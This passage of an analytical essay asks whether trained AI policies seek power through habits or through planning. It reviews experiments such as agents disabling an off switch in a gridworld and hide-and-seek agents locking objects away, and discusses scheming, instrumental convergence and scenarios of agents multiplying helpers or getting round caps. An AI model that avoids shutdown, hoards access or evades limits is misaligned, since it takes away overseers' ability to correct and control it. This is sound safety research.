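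This mistake suggests that the agent had learned something simpler than a goal of owning keys, since that goal would give it no reason to chase keys it already had. A tendency to move towards anything that looks like a key would explain the mistake. The network also had no memory and saw only the current image, so it couldn't carry a plan from one step to the next, though in principle it could have made a new one at each step.

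Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because it did this more often than it opened chests, which made collecting keys easier to learn. They also cite earlier research in which agents with limited experience or computing power often did better at the intended goal when trained on a proxy for it. A limited agent can therefore do well by pursuing the means, as long as the means and the end are correlated.

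Collecting keys helped the agent earn reward in training, and only in the new setting did it collect more than it needed. Collecting the extra keys isn't really power-seeking, because they open nothing and so give the agent no further options. A planner that understood the game would have stopped when it had enough keys. A habit can therefore lead a system to acquire more than it has instrumental reason to, which the traditional argument wouldn't predict.

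Thorstad accepts that a simple agent may come to collect keys for their own sake, but doubts that this tells us much about advanced systems. When he asked the language model GPT-4o about hoarding keys, it replied that this would be counterproductive because the game rewards opened chests. But a system could still have a habit even if it can explain why the habit is a mistake. Still, Thorstad is right that no known example of goal misgeneralization comes close to an agent that would disempower humanity.

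The reward in this experiment was correct, but a faulty reward can also turn a means into an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state world. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a final state with a large reward, after which it has to start again. Suppose the final reward is 20 and a round trip takes about 100 steps. If the designers mistakenly give the intermediate state a reward of 1, an agent that stays there collects 1 per step, while one that keeps completing the trip averages about 0.2. The best policy under the mistaken reward is therefore to stay in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst possible result under the true reward.

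Marklund and colleagues also prove that a common way of learning rewards from people's choices can produce this mistake, because people often choose things for what those things lead to. Their agent does what it is rewarded for, but the key-collecting agent shows that designers can have the same problem even when they reward the right thing.

### A button that disables the off switch

Avoiding shutdown can become a habit in the same way. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small test worlds, including one with an off switch. The agent has to walk through a corridor to a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point per step. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends. Episodes last at most 100 steps. The agent can disable the off switch by pressing a button that is off the direct route.

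According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this world, the direct route takes 8 steps and the route past the button takes 12. An agent that freezes loses about 100 points.

| Route | Score if it doesn't freeze | Score if it freezes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 42 | About −100 | About −29 |
| Past the button | 38 | Cannot happen | 38 |

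Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was sometimes unstable. Both algorithms used small networks with no built-in planning. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow was indifferent to the interruptions and did not learn to press it.

The difference comes from how the two algorithms learn. A2C estimates how well the agent does under its current policy, including the episodes in which it freezes, so it gives the direct route a low value. Rainbow estimates how good each action would be if the agent acted as well as possible afterwards. When the agent tries to move left through the corridor, the freezing mechanism replaces this with a move up into a wall. Rainbow then lowers its estimate for moving up but keeps a high one for moving left, as if the agent could avoid moving up next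 time. It therefore still values the direct route above the detour. To get this result, Leike and colleagues had to change their implementation slightly so that Rainbow learned from the move the agent actually made, not the one it had chosen.

Pressing the button is optimal under the reward function, so someone reasoning from optimal policies would expect both agents to press it. But each agent's behavior depended on whether its learning method credited the button with preventing interruptions. Training directly rewarded disabling the switch, and the agents faced the same layout throughout. The experiment gives no reason to think the A2C agent would have looked for another way to keep running if the button were removed.

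### Hiders that lock everything away

A far more elaborate example comes from OpenAI's simulated game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could drag objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. At each step, the hiders gained 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point otherwise, while the seekers got the reverse. Neither team earned points for handling objects. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each episode, and nobody scored during that time.

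The two teams learned by playing against each other, and each new strategy made another one worth learning.

| Episodes played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
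| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

By the end, the hiders were securing objects they didn't need, to keep them from the seekers. In a variant of the game, the seekers tried to eat food pellets and the hiders lost points for each pellet eaten. The hiders pushed the seekers, who could not yet move, into a corner and trapped them there with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

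These are clear cases of power-seeking in the behavioural sense, but all of these behaviours increased reward during training. A policy could have learned even an inventive-looking one, such as riding on a box, without thinking ahead. Agents that try many variations over hundreds of millions of games will sometimes, by chance, find one that works, and training then reinforces it.

There is also some evidence that training itself helped identify what was useful. The critic, which was used only during training, could see the whole area, including things hidden from the agents. When Baker and colleagues limited the critic to what the agents could see, the same amount of compute was not enough for the hiders to learn to lock the ramps away.

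These results don't prove that the trained agents relied only on heuristics, because the agents had a memory and networks can learn to plan even if nobody builds planning into them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found plans inside an agent trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and showed that altering these plans changed the agent's behaviour. The agent's planning method resembled a search that runs forwards from the present and backwards from the goal. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports behaviour that looks like planning in agents that forage among predators, also without a built-in planner.

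Other tests by Baker and colleagues suggest that the hiders' skills depended heavily on the game. The researchers trained agents on a new task, building a shelter around a post. Agents that had already played hide-and-seek learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, and did no better in the end. Without further training, however, the hiders coped fairly well with three or four ramps instead of two, and their score fell only gradually.

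### Does further training remove the habit?

A habit might persist in a new setting only because training has stopped. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested what happens if training continues with a different aim. Their agents first learned to reach one kind of object in small mazes, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach another kind. The researchers then tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, many of them new to the agent, by placing each pair in mazes and recording which object the agent reached first.

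The agent kept its preferences from the first stage through the second, even for features that were irrelevant to the new task. If the two target objects shared a feature, such as their colour, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned less about the new object's other feature. Early preferences can therefore affect what an agent learns later. None of the objects served as a means to anything else, so the experiment does not show that these preferences lead to power-seeking.

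The agents' choices were also surprisingly consistent, though nothing in training required this. For each agent, Brown and Young used some of its choices to give every object a single score. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs. This result weakens the argument that only an agent with a represented goal would respond consistently across many unfamiliar situations. An agent with a fixed strength of attraction to each shape and colour would also choose consistently, without predicting any outcomes. But like the office robot's heuristics, such attractions can guide the agent only when the new objects look something like the old ones.

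Researchers can also reward power directly. The agents in *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) learned to maximise empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future. In Crafter, a simple survival game, they gathered many materials, made tools, and learned to kill or dodge enemies. This shows that agents can learn to accumulate power when they are trained to, but it gives little evidence about how often other rewards would have the same effect.

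### Staying upright for the wrong reward

Parts of training other than the reward can also lead an agent to survive longer. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions for itself. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) used recordings of a simulated one-legged robot meant to hop forwards quickly without falling. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. The resulting agents still kept the robot upright, and did so for longer than agents trained to imitate the recordings. Some also did better at the original task than agents trained on the true rewards.

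The explanation lies partly in the algorithm and partly in the data. Offline algorithms often assign low value to situations missing from their recordings, since those situations can't be tested. Recordings of failures also tend to be short, because an episode ends when the robot falls. Staying upright therefore keeps the agent in situations the data covers, whatever the reward.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing a key and lava. Recordings stop early if the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. A cautious learner treats the short recordings as having the worst possible outcome, so it learns to go to the key. All three kinds of wrong reward produced the same policy.

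This route to self-preservation differs from the one in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, which depends on changes in reward redirecting the outcome. Here the outcome stayed the same when the researchers changed the reward. The "survival instinct" in the paper's title doesn't require the policy to represent survival, since the tendency comes from the learning method and the recordings. Li and colleagues also warn that recordings can have the opposite bias, and the same caution would then keep an agent close to bad behaviour.

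### Bacteria and termites

Living things also secure resources without representing their own survival. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in nearly straight runs, separated by brief tumbles that point it in a new direction. In a uniform liquid, a run lasts about 1 second on average and a tumble about 0.1 seconds, according to *Run-and-tumble particles learning chemotaxis*. In a process called chemotaxis, the cell compares the current concentration of a nutrient with that of a moment ago, and runs for longer if the concentration has risen.

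A small difference in timing is enough for a cell to climb toward food. Suppose a cell can swim only up or down a food gradient, and it alternates between runs of 1.5 seconds up and 1 second down. Each pair of runs takes 2.7 seconds, including two tumbles, and moves the cell up by the distance it swims in half a second. The cell therefore climbs at nearly a fifth of its swimming speed, without knowing where the food is or comparing possible routes.

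*Bacterial Chemotaxis* calls this behaviour "metabolism-independent" in some species, including *E. coli*, because the cell responds directly to the chemical around it and not to the state of its own metabolism. Such a cell could swim towards an attractant it had no use for, much as the agent in the maze collected keys that opened nothing. Unlike a thermostat, which has a fixed setting, the cell keeps adjusting its point of comparison to the concentration it has recently met, so it has no favoured concentration.

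*Evolution of Taxis Responses in Virtual Bacteria* describes a simulation in which natural selection plays the part of training. Each virtual bacterium starts with signalling proteins that don't affect one another. The bacteria swim for a fixed time, and the simulation then selects which ones replicate based on how much of a stimulus they encountered. The network of proteins corresponds to the policy, the stimulus to the reward, and replication to reinforcement. Cells whose proteins happen to keep them near the source leave more copies, so the population improves even though no cell works out why being there is useful.

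Selection has a similar effect on real cells. *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* describes bacteria that lacked the gene *cheR*, which normally helps them adjust their point of comparison. After evolving in the laboratory, the bacteria still couldn't adjust quickly, and their runs became longer in both directions. But runs towards the attractant lengthened more, so the bacteria climbed the gradient about as well as the original strain, through a different mechanism.

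Heuristics without planning can produce complex results. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared a termite mound with the church it resembles, Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família in Barcelona. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* quotes his remark that "There is no Gaudí in the termite castle." The article discusses both natural selection and the selection of behaviour by its consequences within an animal's life, the second of which is closer to reinforcement learning.

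Bacteria show that self-preservation doesn't require a goal, but not that every trained system will develop it. Evolution nearly always favours survival to some degree, because organisms have to survive long enough to reproduce. AI training reinforces staying active only where this leads to reward or where some other feature of the training favours it.

### Habits depend on their history

Even a learned habit of avoiding destruction may fail after a small change in the environment. In another of Leike and colleagues' test worlds, the agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. The researchers trained agents with the bridge in one position and then moved it by one cell. A2C and Rainbow both did very badly, averaging −78.5 and −72.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. They had trained on only one layout, and what they had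 learned about safety applied only to that layout. The key-collecting agent had trained on 100,000 mazes, which helps explain why its habit carried over so well.

Training can also make an agent seek shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier model in which shutdown gives a reward of zero and all other rewards are negative, so the optimal agent shuts down. The same incentive could train a simple policy to approach the off switch by habit. A policy may also be indifferent to shutdown, as the Rainbow agent was to the interruptions.

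Developers can also try to remove an unwanted habit by including training situations where it doesn't increase reward. How many they need depends partly on how precisely training optimises. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves a result about this for rewards scaled so that the total lies between 0 and 1. If surplus keys appear in 1 of every 200 training mazes, an agent that is perfect in the other 199 and scores zero in that one falls short of the best possible average by at most 0.005. Training that only gets within 0.01 of the best average may well produce such an agent.

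Their alternative is to keep choosing the mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. An agent that hoards keys would then get more and more mazes in which hoarding hurts its performance. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training on randomly generated levels produced goal misgeneralization, while methods based on this idea reduced it but did not always prevent it.

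A similar remedy worked for language-model agents that had learned to use a tool whenever a prompt contained a superficial cue. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), this habit largely disappeared when the cue matched the right tool less than about 80% of the time, and a reward for using tools only when necessary eliminated it.

These remedies require developers to create the relevant situations and reward the right behaviour in them. This is easy when the unwanted habit is collecting surplus keys in a maze. It is harder when the habit is acquiring computing power or access to other systems, because developers would need realistic tasks in which having more of these is useless or harmful, and would have to notice when an agent took more than it needed.

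## What does planning towards a goal add, and does the catastrophe argument need it?

A system that plans towards a goal can do several things that a system with only habits cannot, though fewer than one might expect. Habits work well in conditions like those in which they formed. Planning helps when conditions change, when someone gets in the way, and when a task has many steps. An AI system that took power from humanity would face all three difficulties, and it could not have practised taking power in training.

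### Habits and plans compared

Compare the delivery robot that runs on heuristics with the one that searches for the plan that will deliver the most parcels.

The planner's clearest advantage is that it can find means that training never reinforced. Suppose the office buys a cabinet of spare batteries, and neither robot has ever swapped one. If the planner's model of the world covers batteries, it can work out that a swap takes two minutes and a charge takes an hour, so it may start swapping on the first day. The other robot will open the cabinet only by chance or if something about the cabinet, such as a green light, triggers a learned response. Further training could then make swapping a habit, but this takes repeated attempts, which is a serious handicap if people intervene after the first one.

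Planning helps less with switching from one known means to another. Suppose there are six routes to the lift and builders may close any of them. The heuristic robot doesn't need a separate response for each of the 64 combinations of open and closed routes. A single rule, "if this route is closed, try the next", will get it to the lift whenever any route is open. So a system that keeps getting round obstacles may only be going down a list. The planner does better when every route is closed, because it can look for a means that isn't on the list, such as asking a member of staff to carry the parcel.

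A planner can also tell when a means has become useless, unlike the agent that hoarded keys in a maze. But it can still keep acquiring things that are barely useful. Suppose a tenth spare battery would raise the robot's chance of finishing its round from 99.98% to 99.99%. A planner that cares only about finishing will take the battery if doing so doesn't hinder finishing in some other way, and will then consider an eleventh on the same basis.

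The last difference is that a planner can check its results against the intended outcome in any long project, because it represents what the finished work should be like. Suppose a job has 50 steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time. If a single uncorrected mistake ruins the job, the system will finish it about 8% of the time. If it checks each result and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, it will finish about 78% of the time. Heuristics can also sustain a long project if each completed step provides the cue for the next, but the project is then disrupted whenever those cues are disturbed.

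### The wasp that keeps checking its burrow

The standard illustration of this weakness is the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check that all is well, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the best-known version of the story, an experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

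The real wasps were less predictable. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to an 1879 report by the French naturalist Henri Fabre and follows the later research.

| Observer | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre | One colony of *Sphex* | Wasps kept going back in, one of them forty times |
| Fabre | Another colony of the same species | After two or three repeats, wasps began to drag the cricket straight in |
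| George and Elizabeth Peckham | An American *Sphex* | Dragged the prey straight in after four to seven repeats |
| Gerard Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repeats before the wasp changed its behaviour |
| Walter Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Jane Brockmann | 31 great golden digger wasps | 12 repeated the visit all fifteen times, 10 broke the pattern, 5 gave up the search, and 4 didn't finish for other reasons |

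The engineer Dean Wooldridge introduced the story to cognitive scientists in 1963 but left out the wasps that broke the pattern, although Keijzer found the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph of Wooldridge's likely source. Even the repetition may be useful. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow to pull the prey in, and Brockmann thought the repeated visits helped keep prey from getting stuck.

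Wasps can also keep up fairly long projects. Baerends found that *Ammophila adriaansei* tends several nests at once, each at a different stage. She inspects a nest, notes how much the larva has grown and how many caterpillars are left, and adjusts how much food she brings for the rest of that day and even the next. Teschner watched another wasp lose her caterpillar down a sandy slope six times. On the seventh attempt, the wasp gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the entrance and braked it with her legs while she turned round.

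None of this proves that wasps plan, but it shows how easily an observer can see one rigid response and wrongly conclude that all of the animal's behavior is rigid. Observers can make the same mistake with AI systems, since a network that fails absurdly on one test may adapt well elsewhere.

### A reusable engine for reasoning about means

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith treats the difference between sphex-ish and flexible systems as a matter of degree. A sphex-ish system stops promoting its apparent goal when its circumstances change a little, while a more flexible one finds another way to promote it. He suspects humans are somewhere in the middle.

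People have what he calls a "repurposable instrumental reasoning engine". Someone given a task they have never done before can usually work out how to do it, and often does a decent job at the first attempt. But much of what people do is habitual. Someone who didn't want a biscuit walks past the jar and finds that they have taken one. A chief executive may rely on gut instinct, and an honest person doesn't usually calculate whether honesty will benefit them.

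Carlsmith expects AI systems to be mixed in the same way, because training encourages both habits and explicit reasoning about means and ends. Developers want systems that can do many kinds of work and deal with unexpected obstacles, which favours explicit reasoning. But habits are quick and take little computation. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often beat one who reasons through every trade, even though the same rules would misfire in a cryptocurrency market. Every real system has limited computing power and experience, so even a very advanced one may do better by keeping some habits.

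In a mixed system, skills and values may also be hard to separate. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will slow him down and distract him. Similarly, an AI system that only pretended to share its developers' aims might do its tasks less well than one that really shared them. Its weaker performance would not make it harmless, and Carlsmith points out that messy motives are compatible with seeking power, since humans have messy motives and often seek power.

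### Between a routine and a planner

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner have proposed a detailed account of such a mixture in people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), explains their view that human values are "shards", influences on decision-making that become active in particular contexts. When a friend's smile triggers a person's reward system, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet up or tell a joke. This gradually builds a shard that favours similar choices.

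A shard may start as only a heuristic, as when a child sees juice and reaches for it. As the child learns more about the world, the same shard can make the child more likely to choose a plan because it leads to juice, even when the juice is out of sight. Pope and Turner describe this as bidding, in which each active shard makes some plans more likely to be chosen and others less likely.

Suppose the office robot has two shards. One favours delivering parcels, and the other, formed when staff penalised the robot for hitting a printer, opposes interfering with office equipment. The first gives a plan to unplug the router a score of +5 and the second gives it −8, so the robot rejects the plan. But if the second shard responds only to equipment the robot can see, and the router is behind a panel, the total is +5 and the robot unplugs the router.

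Such a robot has no single goal, but it represents favoured outcomes and uses them to choose between plans. It therefore has internally represented goals, though each is active only some of the time. Instrumental convergence can even occur inside it, because nearly every shard will support a plan to charge the battery as a means to its own favoured outcome. The shards can also restrain one another, much as a concern for fairness keeps most people from robbing banks. Whether this happens in a new situation depends on which shards become active.

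Reasoning about means can be a learned habit. Training on many different tasks could reinforce a routine such as "work out what is missing, list the ways to get it, and try the most promising". Like any heuristic, this routine would run only in certain contexts, perhaps whenever the system had an unfinished task. But it would choose steps by their expected results, so it could find means that training had never reinforced. The task would supply the goal, and the system might have no goals between tasks.

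A learned habit of planning can also limit which plans a system considers. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) imagines an AI system that makes Walmart as profitable as possible. The system thinks strategically and forecasts the market, but it would never build nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains. It has learned to act like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, and such people consider only certain kinds of plan.

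Searching for plans with the best represented score doesn't guarantee that a system will pursue anything coherently either. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope describe a hospital system that plans operations. It asks a language model for possible plans, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. One might expect the system to become more ruthless about avoiding lawsuits as it considers more plans, and eventually to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery.

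Belrose and Pope think it would instead find plans that exploit the classifier's flaws. The classifier learned which features of old plans tend to go with lawsuits, so the best-scoring plan might have staff clean the operating theatre over and over and never operate. A plan that mentioned blackmail would score worse than one that replaced the blackmail with more cleaning.

The example shows that a system can have a represented objective and a powerful search without being the kind of planner that the traditional argument describes. But the result depends on how the system scores its plans. The classifier reacts to a plan's wording, much as a heuristic reacts to a green light. Suppose the hospital replaced it with an accurate model of how patients, lawyers and managers would respond to each plan. Blackmail could then score well if it would prevent lawsuits, though the language model would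 still have to suggest it. So planning makes dangerous new means more likely only if the search reaches them and the system can predict what they would achieve.

### Power to a catastrophic degree

A system can seek some power without being a threat to humanity. Thorstad notes that he pursues money mildly, in that he hopes to receive his salary every month, but very few people want to control the world. The argument for an AI catastrophe therefore needs what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue some values so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. This is much stronger than the claim that many agents will pursue certain instrumental values.

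The usual informal argument for this claim is that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents would probably pursue power to this degree. Thorstad replies that these two premises need different kinds of misalignment. An agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, and it would not be surprising if developers built something like it. The second premise needs an agent that cares far too little about the harm of disempowering people, or values something else so highly that it outweighs this harm.

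Supporters of the informal argument often point to badly specified objectives. Stuart Russell, for example, imagines a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test more drugs. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim, then put the plan to it. GPT-4o refused on moral grounds. Thorstad argues that an advanced system is unlikely to understand its instructions so crudely. GPT-4o's reply shows that a language model can recognise what people would object to, but an answer in conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act over a long task.

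Thorstad thinks the theorems about optimal policies also don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. They are mainly about avoiding shutdown. An agent that avoids shutdown would be hard to stop if it were already trying to disempower humanity, but the theorems don't show that it would try. An agent could also seek power, in the theorems' sense of being well placed to achieve its goals, in order to save whales. To show that seeking power would lead to catastrophe, we have to know what the agent wants and what it would sacrifice to get it.

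Thorstad's objections apply somewhat differently to a heuristic policy. He expects an agent's other values to hold it back, which assumes that the agent weighs those values against the benefits of power. A habit needn't involve any weighing, so nothing guarantees that it stops at a reasonable point. A habit might well be strong enough, then, for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. But to disempower humanity, a system would have to overcome people who were trying to stop it, and it is unclear whether a habit could do that.

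### When does power serve almost any goal?

The philosopher Christian Tarsney reached a more favourable but still limited conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He describes an agent's position by the lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. Tarsney proves that an agent with a randomly chosen utility function is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, with ties settled at random. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent will choose the more powerful position with probability 1.

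Survival roughly fits this description. A destroyed agent can't affect what happens, while a surviving agent can usually get the same result by doing nothing and has other options as well.

Most real choices involve giving up some options to gain others, and then it may be impossible to say which position has more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In position B, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows the best expected utility for two kinds of agent.

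| Agent | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | About 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | About 0.11 | 0.25 |

The first agent prefers A because it wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the second prefers B because it wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney uses choices like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals are likely to choose. We first need to know something about where their goals come from.

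The difficulty largely disappears if an agent could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility would prefer a different position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent might still decline to seek it if its prospects were already very good or the attempt required large sacrifices. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence may be quite informative about superhuman systems with a real chance of near-absolute power, but much less informative about systems in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from having such power and seeking it is risky.

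Even absolute power need not take power away from anyone else. Tarsney imagines some friends ordering pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza. Power leads to conflict when agents want different things and won't give way.

Tarsney's results assume an agent that maximises expected utility. In familiar situations, a heuristic policy might choose exactly as such an agent would. But nobody has ever had near-absolute power over the world, so no training process could have rewarded a system for taking it. Tarsney's result is therefore most informative in the situation where a heuristic policy is least likely to choose as a maximiser would. A planner could recognise the opportunity from its likely effects, whereas a system without planning would take it only if it happened to resemble something that had been rewarded before.

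### More choices are not the same as survival

J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and asks which choices she would be more likely than chance to make if her desires were random. He finds only three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better cognition, and concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false".

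The third bias comes from comparing one option now with several later ones. Suppose Sia can have one of five prizes, and each day she must either take the one on offer or wait for the next. She takes the first prize only if she prefers it to all the others. If her desires are random, the chance of this is one in five, so she will probably wait.

This is not the same as protecting herself. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. If she picks a complete plan at random and sticks to it, she will probably pull the trigger, because only one of the possible plans starts with the safe option.

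Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. Even if random desires made Sia somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, both could be very unlikely.

One reader objected that none of Gallow's decision problems includes anything like acquiring resources, so they could hardly show a bias towards it. Gallow replied that he had wanted to prove things about every decision problem, not about one in particular. This is a fair defence of the method, but it limits the conclusion. A general proof can show that survival and resources aren't favoured in every possible situation, but not that they aren't favoured in the situations AI systems will actually face, where power, money and computing equipment are useful for many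 things.

Even the bias that comes closest to Bostrom's list is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow grants that Sia has desires, though he says it is reasonable to ask why an intelligent system must have any. Without desires, the biases he derives no longer follow. Sia waits for a later prize because she compares the first prize with the best of the others. A policy with an arbitrary fixed response to each prize makes no such comparison and is as likely to take the first prize as to wait. Training could still have taught it to wait, but we would have to learn this from its training rather than infer it from the choice it faces.

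### Systems that plan and understand their situation

The best-known argument for an AI catastrophe, in Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, applies only to systems that are highly capable, that make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and whose models are good enough to show what the systems could gain from power over people. Carlsmith argues that there will be strong incentives to build such systems. A policy made up only of heuristics falls outside this description, so it is not a counterexample to his argument. Such policies would matter only if developers built them instead of planners.

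In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith uses a more permissive standard, counting a system as goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as though it had goals and reasoned about how to achieve them. He leaves open how the system works inside, so a tangle of heuristics could qualify. But it would have to be quite sophisticated, since it must generalise competently to new situations in the way its supposed goals predict and do the kind of instrumental reasoning that convergence arguments depend on. He also considers confusion about goal-directedness one of the most likely ways that thinking about AI alignment could have gone badly wrong.

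Scheming requires still more. A system that behaves well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later must be ready to drop that behaviour when the strategy calls for it. Carlsmith contrasts this with AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. AlphaStar adapts to many situations in ways that help it win, but it is brittle in others. It can play well without working out that doing so will bring it power after training. Similarly, an AI assistant might learn to be helpful mostly through good habits, and we would need a separate reason to think that it was also a long-term strategist.

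Companies may not want systems that pursue goals as single-mindedly as possible. Grace observes that employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways. If strongly goal-directed systems tend to do things their users dislike, users have a reason to buy less goal-directed ones. But users also want systems that can do difficult work unsupervised, and fixed routines become less useful as that work becomes more varied. The most profitable systems may well plan a great deal within their tasks and much less outside them.

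### Could habits alone disempower people?

A catastrophe can happen without a planner. A virus can kill millions of people without representing anything. A harmful habit in an AI system could also become widespread, because a company can run a million copies of the same network. If an agent had learned to begin every large job by launching two helpers, and each helper did the same, thirty rounds would produce more than a billion new helpers without any of them planning to multiply.

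Habits may also become more general as training becomes more varied. An agent that has worked on thousands of open-ended projects could learn to ask for more access than it needs, treat any refusal as an obstacle, and keep its work running until the project is finished. These habits depend on features that many situations share, so they would carry over much further than an attraction to a green light. If people relied on such agents to run companies, power grids and governments, people might gradually lose control without any agent having tried to take it.

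AI systems could even find new means by trial and error, without any agent planning them. If developers keep training on whatever worked, a behavior that one copy stumbled on can become habitual in every copy. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents may have found their strategies this way, but they had millions of games to practise in and could try again after each defeat. An AI system that tried to take over a power grid by trial and error would probably fail many times first, and people would notice.

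The main reason to doubt that habits would be enough is that they may fail in unfamiliar circumstances. Grace describes a system made of a huge number of if-then reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". She thinks such a system could tidy a house or run someone's social media accounts. But no part of it looks for ways to get the house clean, so we shouldn't expect it to find strange new ways to do so, or to pursue that outcome reliably when circumstances change. People who wanted to stop it could change the circumstances, as Fabre did when he kept moving the cricket. A billion helpers would stop multiplying if the company capped the number of programs an agent could run, unless one of them had a way round the cap.

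A planner might look for a way to gain power, but only if its goal gave it a reason to. Grace points out that someone who cares only about winning a timed game of chess has no reason to spend the game accumulating resources. A system whose goals end with each short task may likewise find that a bid for power isn't worth the time, however well it plans. A system with a task that lasts for years has more time to benefit from what it gains. In Grace's view, how much goal-directedness a disaster would take is an empirical question that nobody has yet answered.

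## How can one tell whether a trained policy has a goal, and does it matter?

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that having a goal just means behaving in certain ways. On this view, a robot "wants" to deliver parcels if describing it that way helps us predict what it will do, and no fact about its circuits could show that we were wrong.

The best-known version of this idea is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". We take this stance when we treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. Sometimes we can instead predict its behaviour from its physics or its design. Someone playing against a chess computer can't trace its calculations, but can expect it to capture an undefended queen. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if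 it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us anticipate what bears might do as the climate changes, whatever goes on in their heads.

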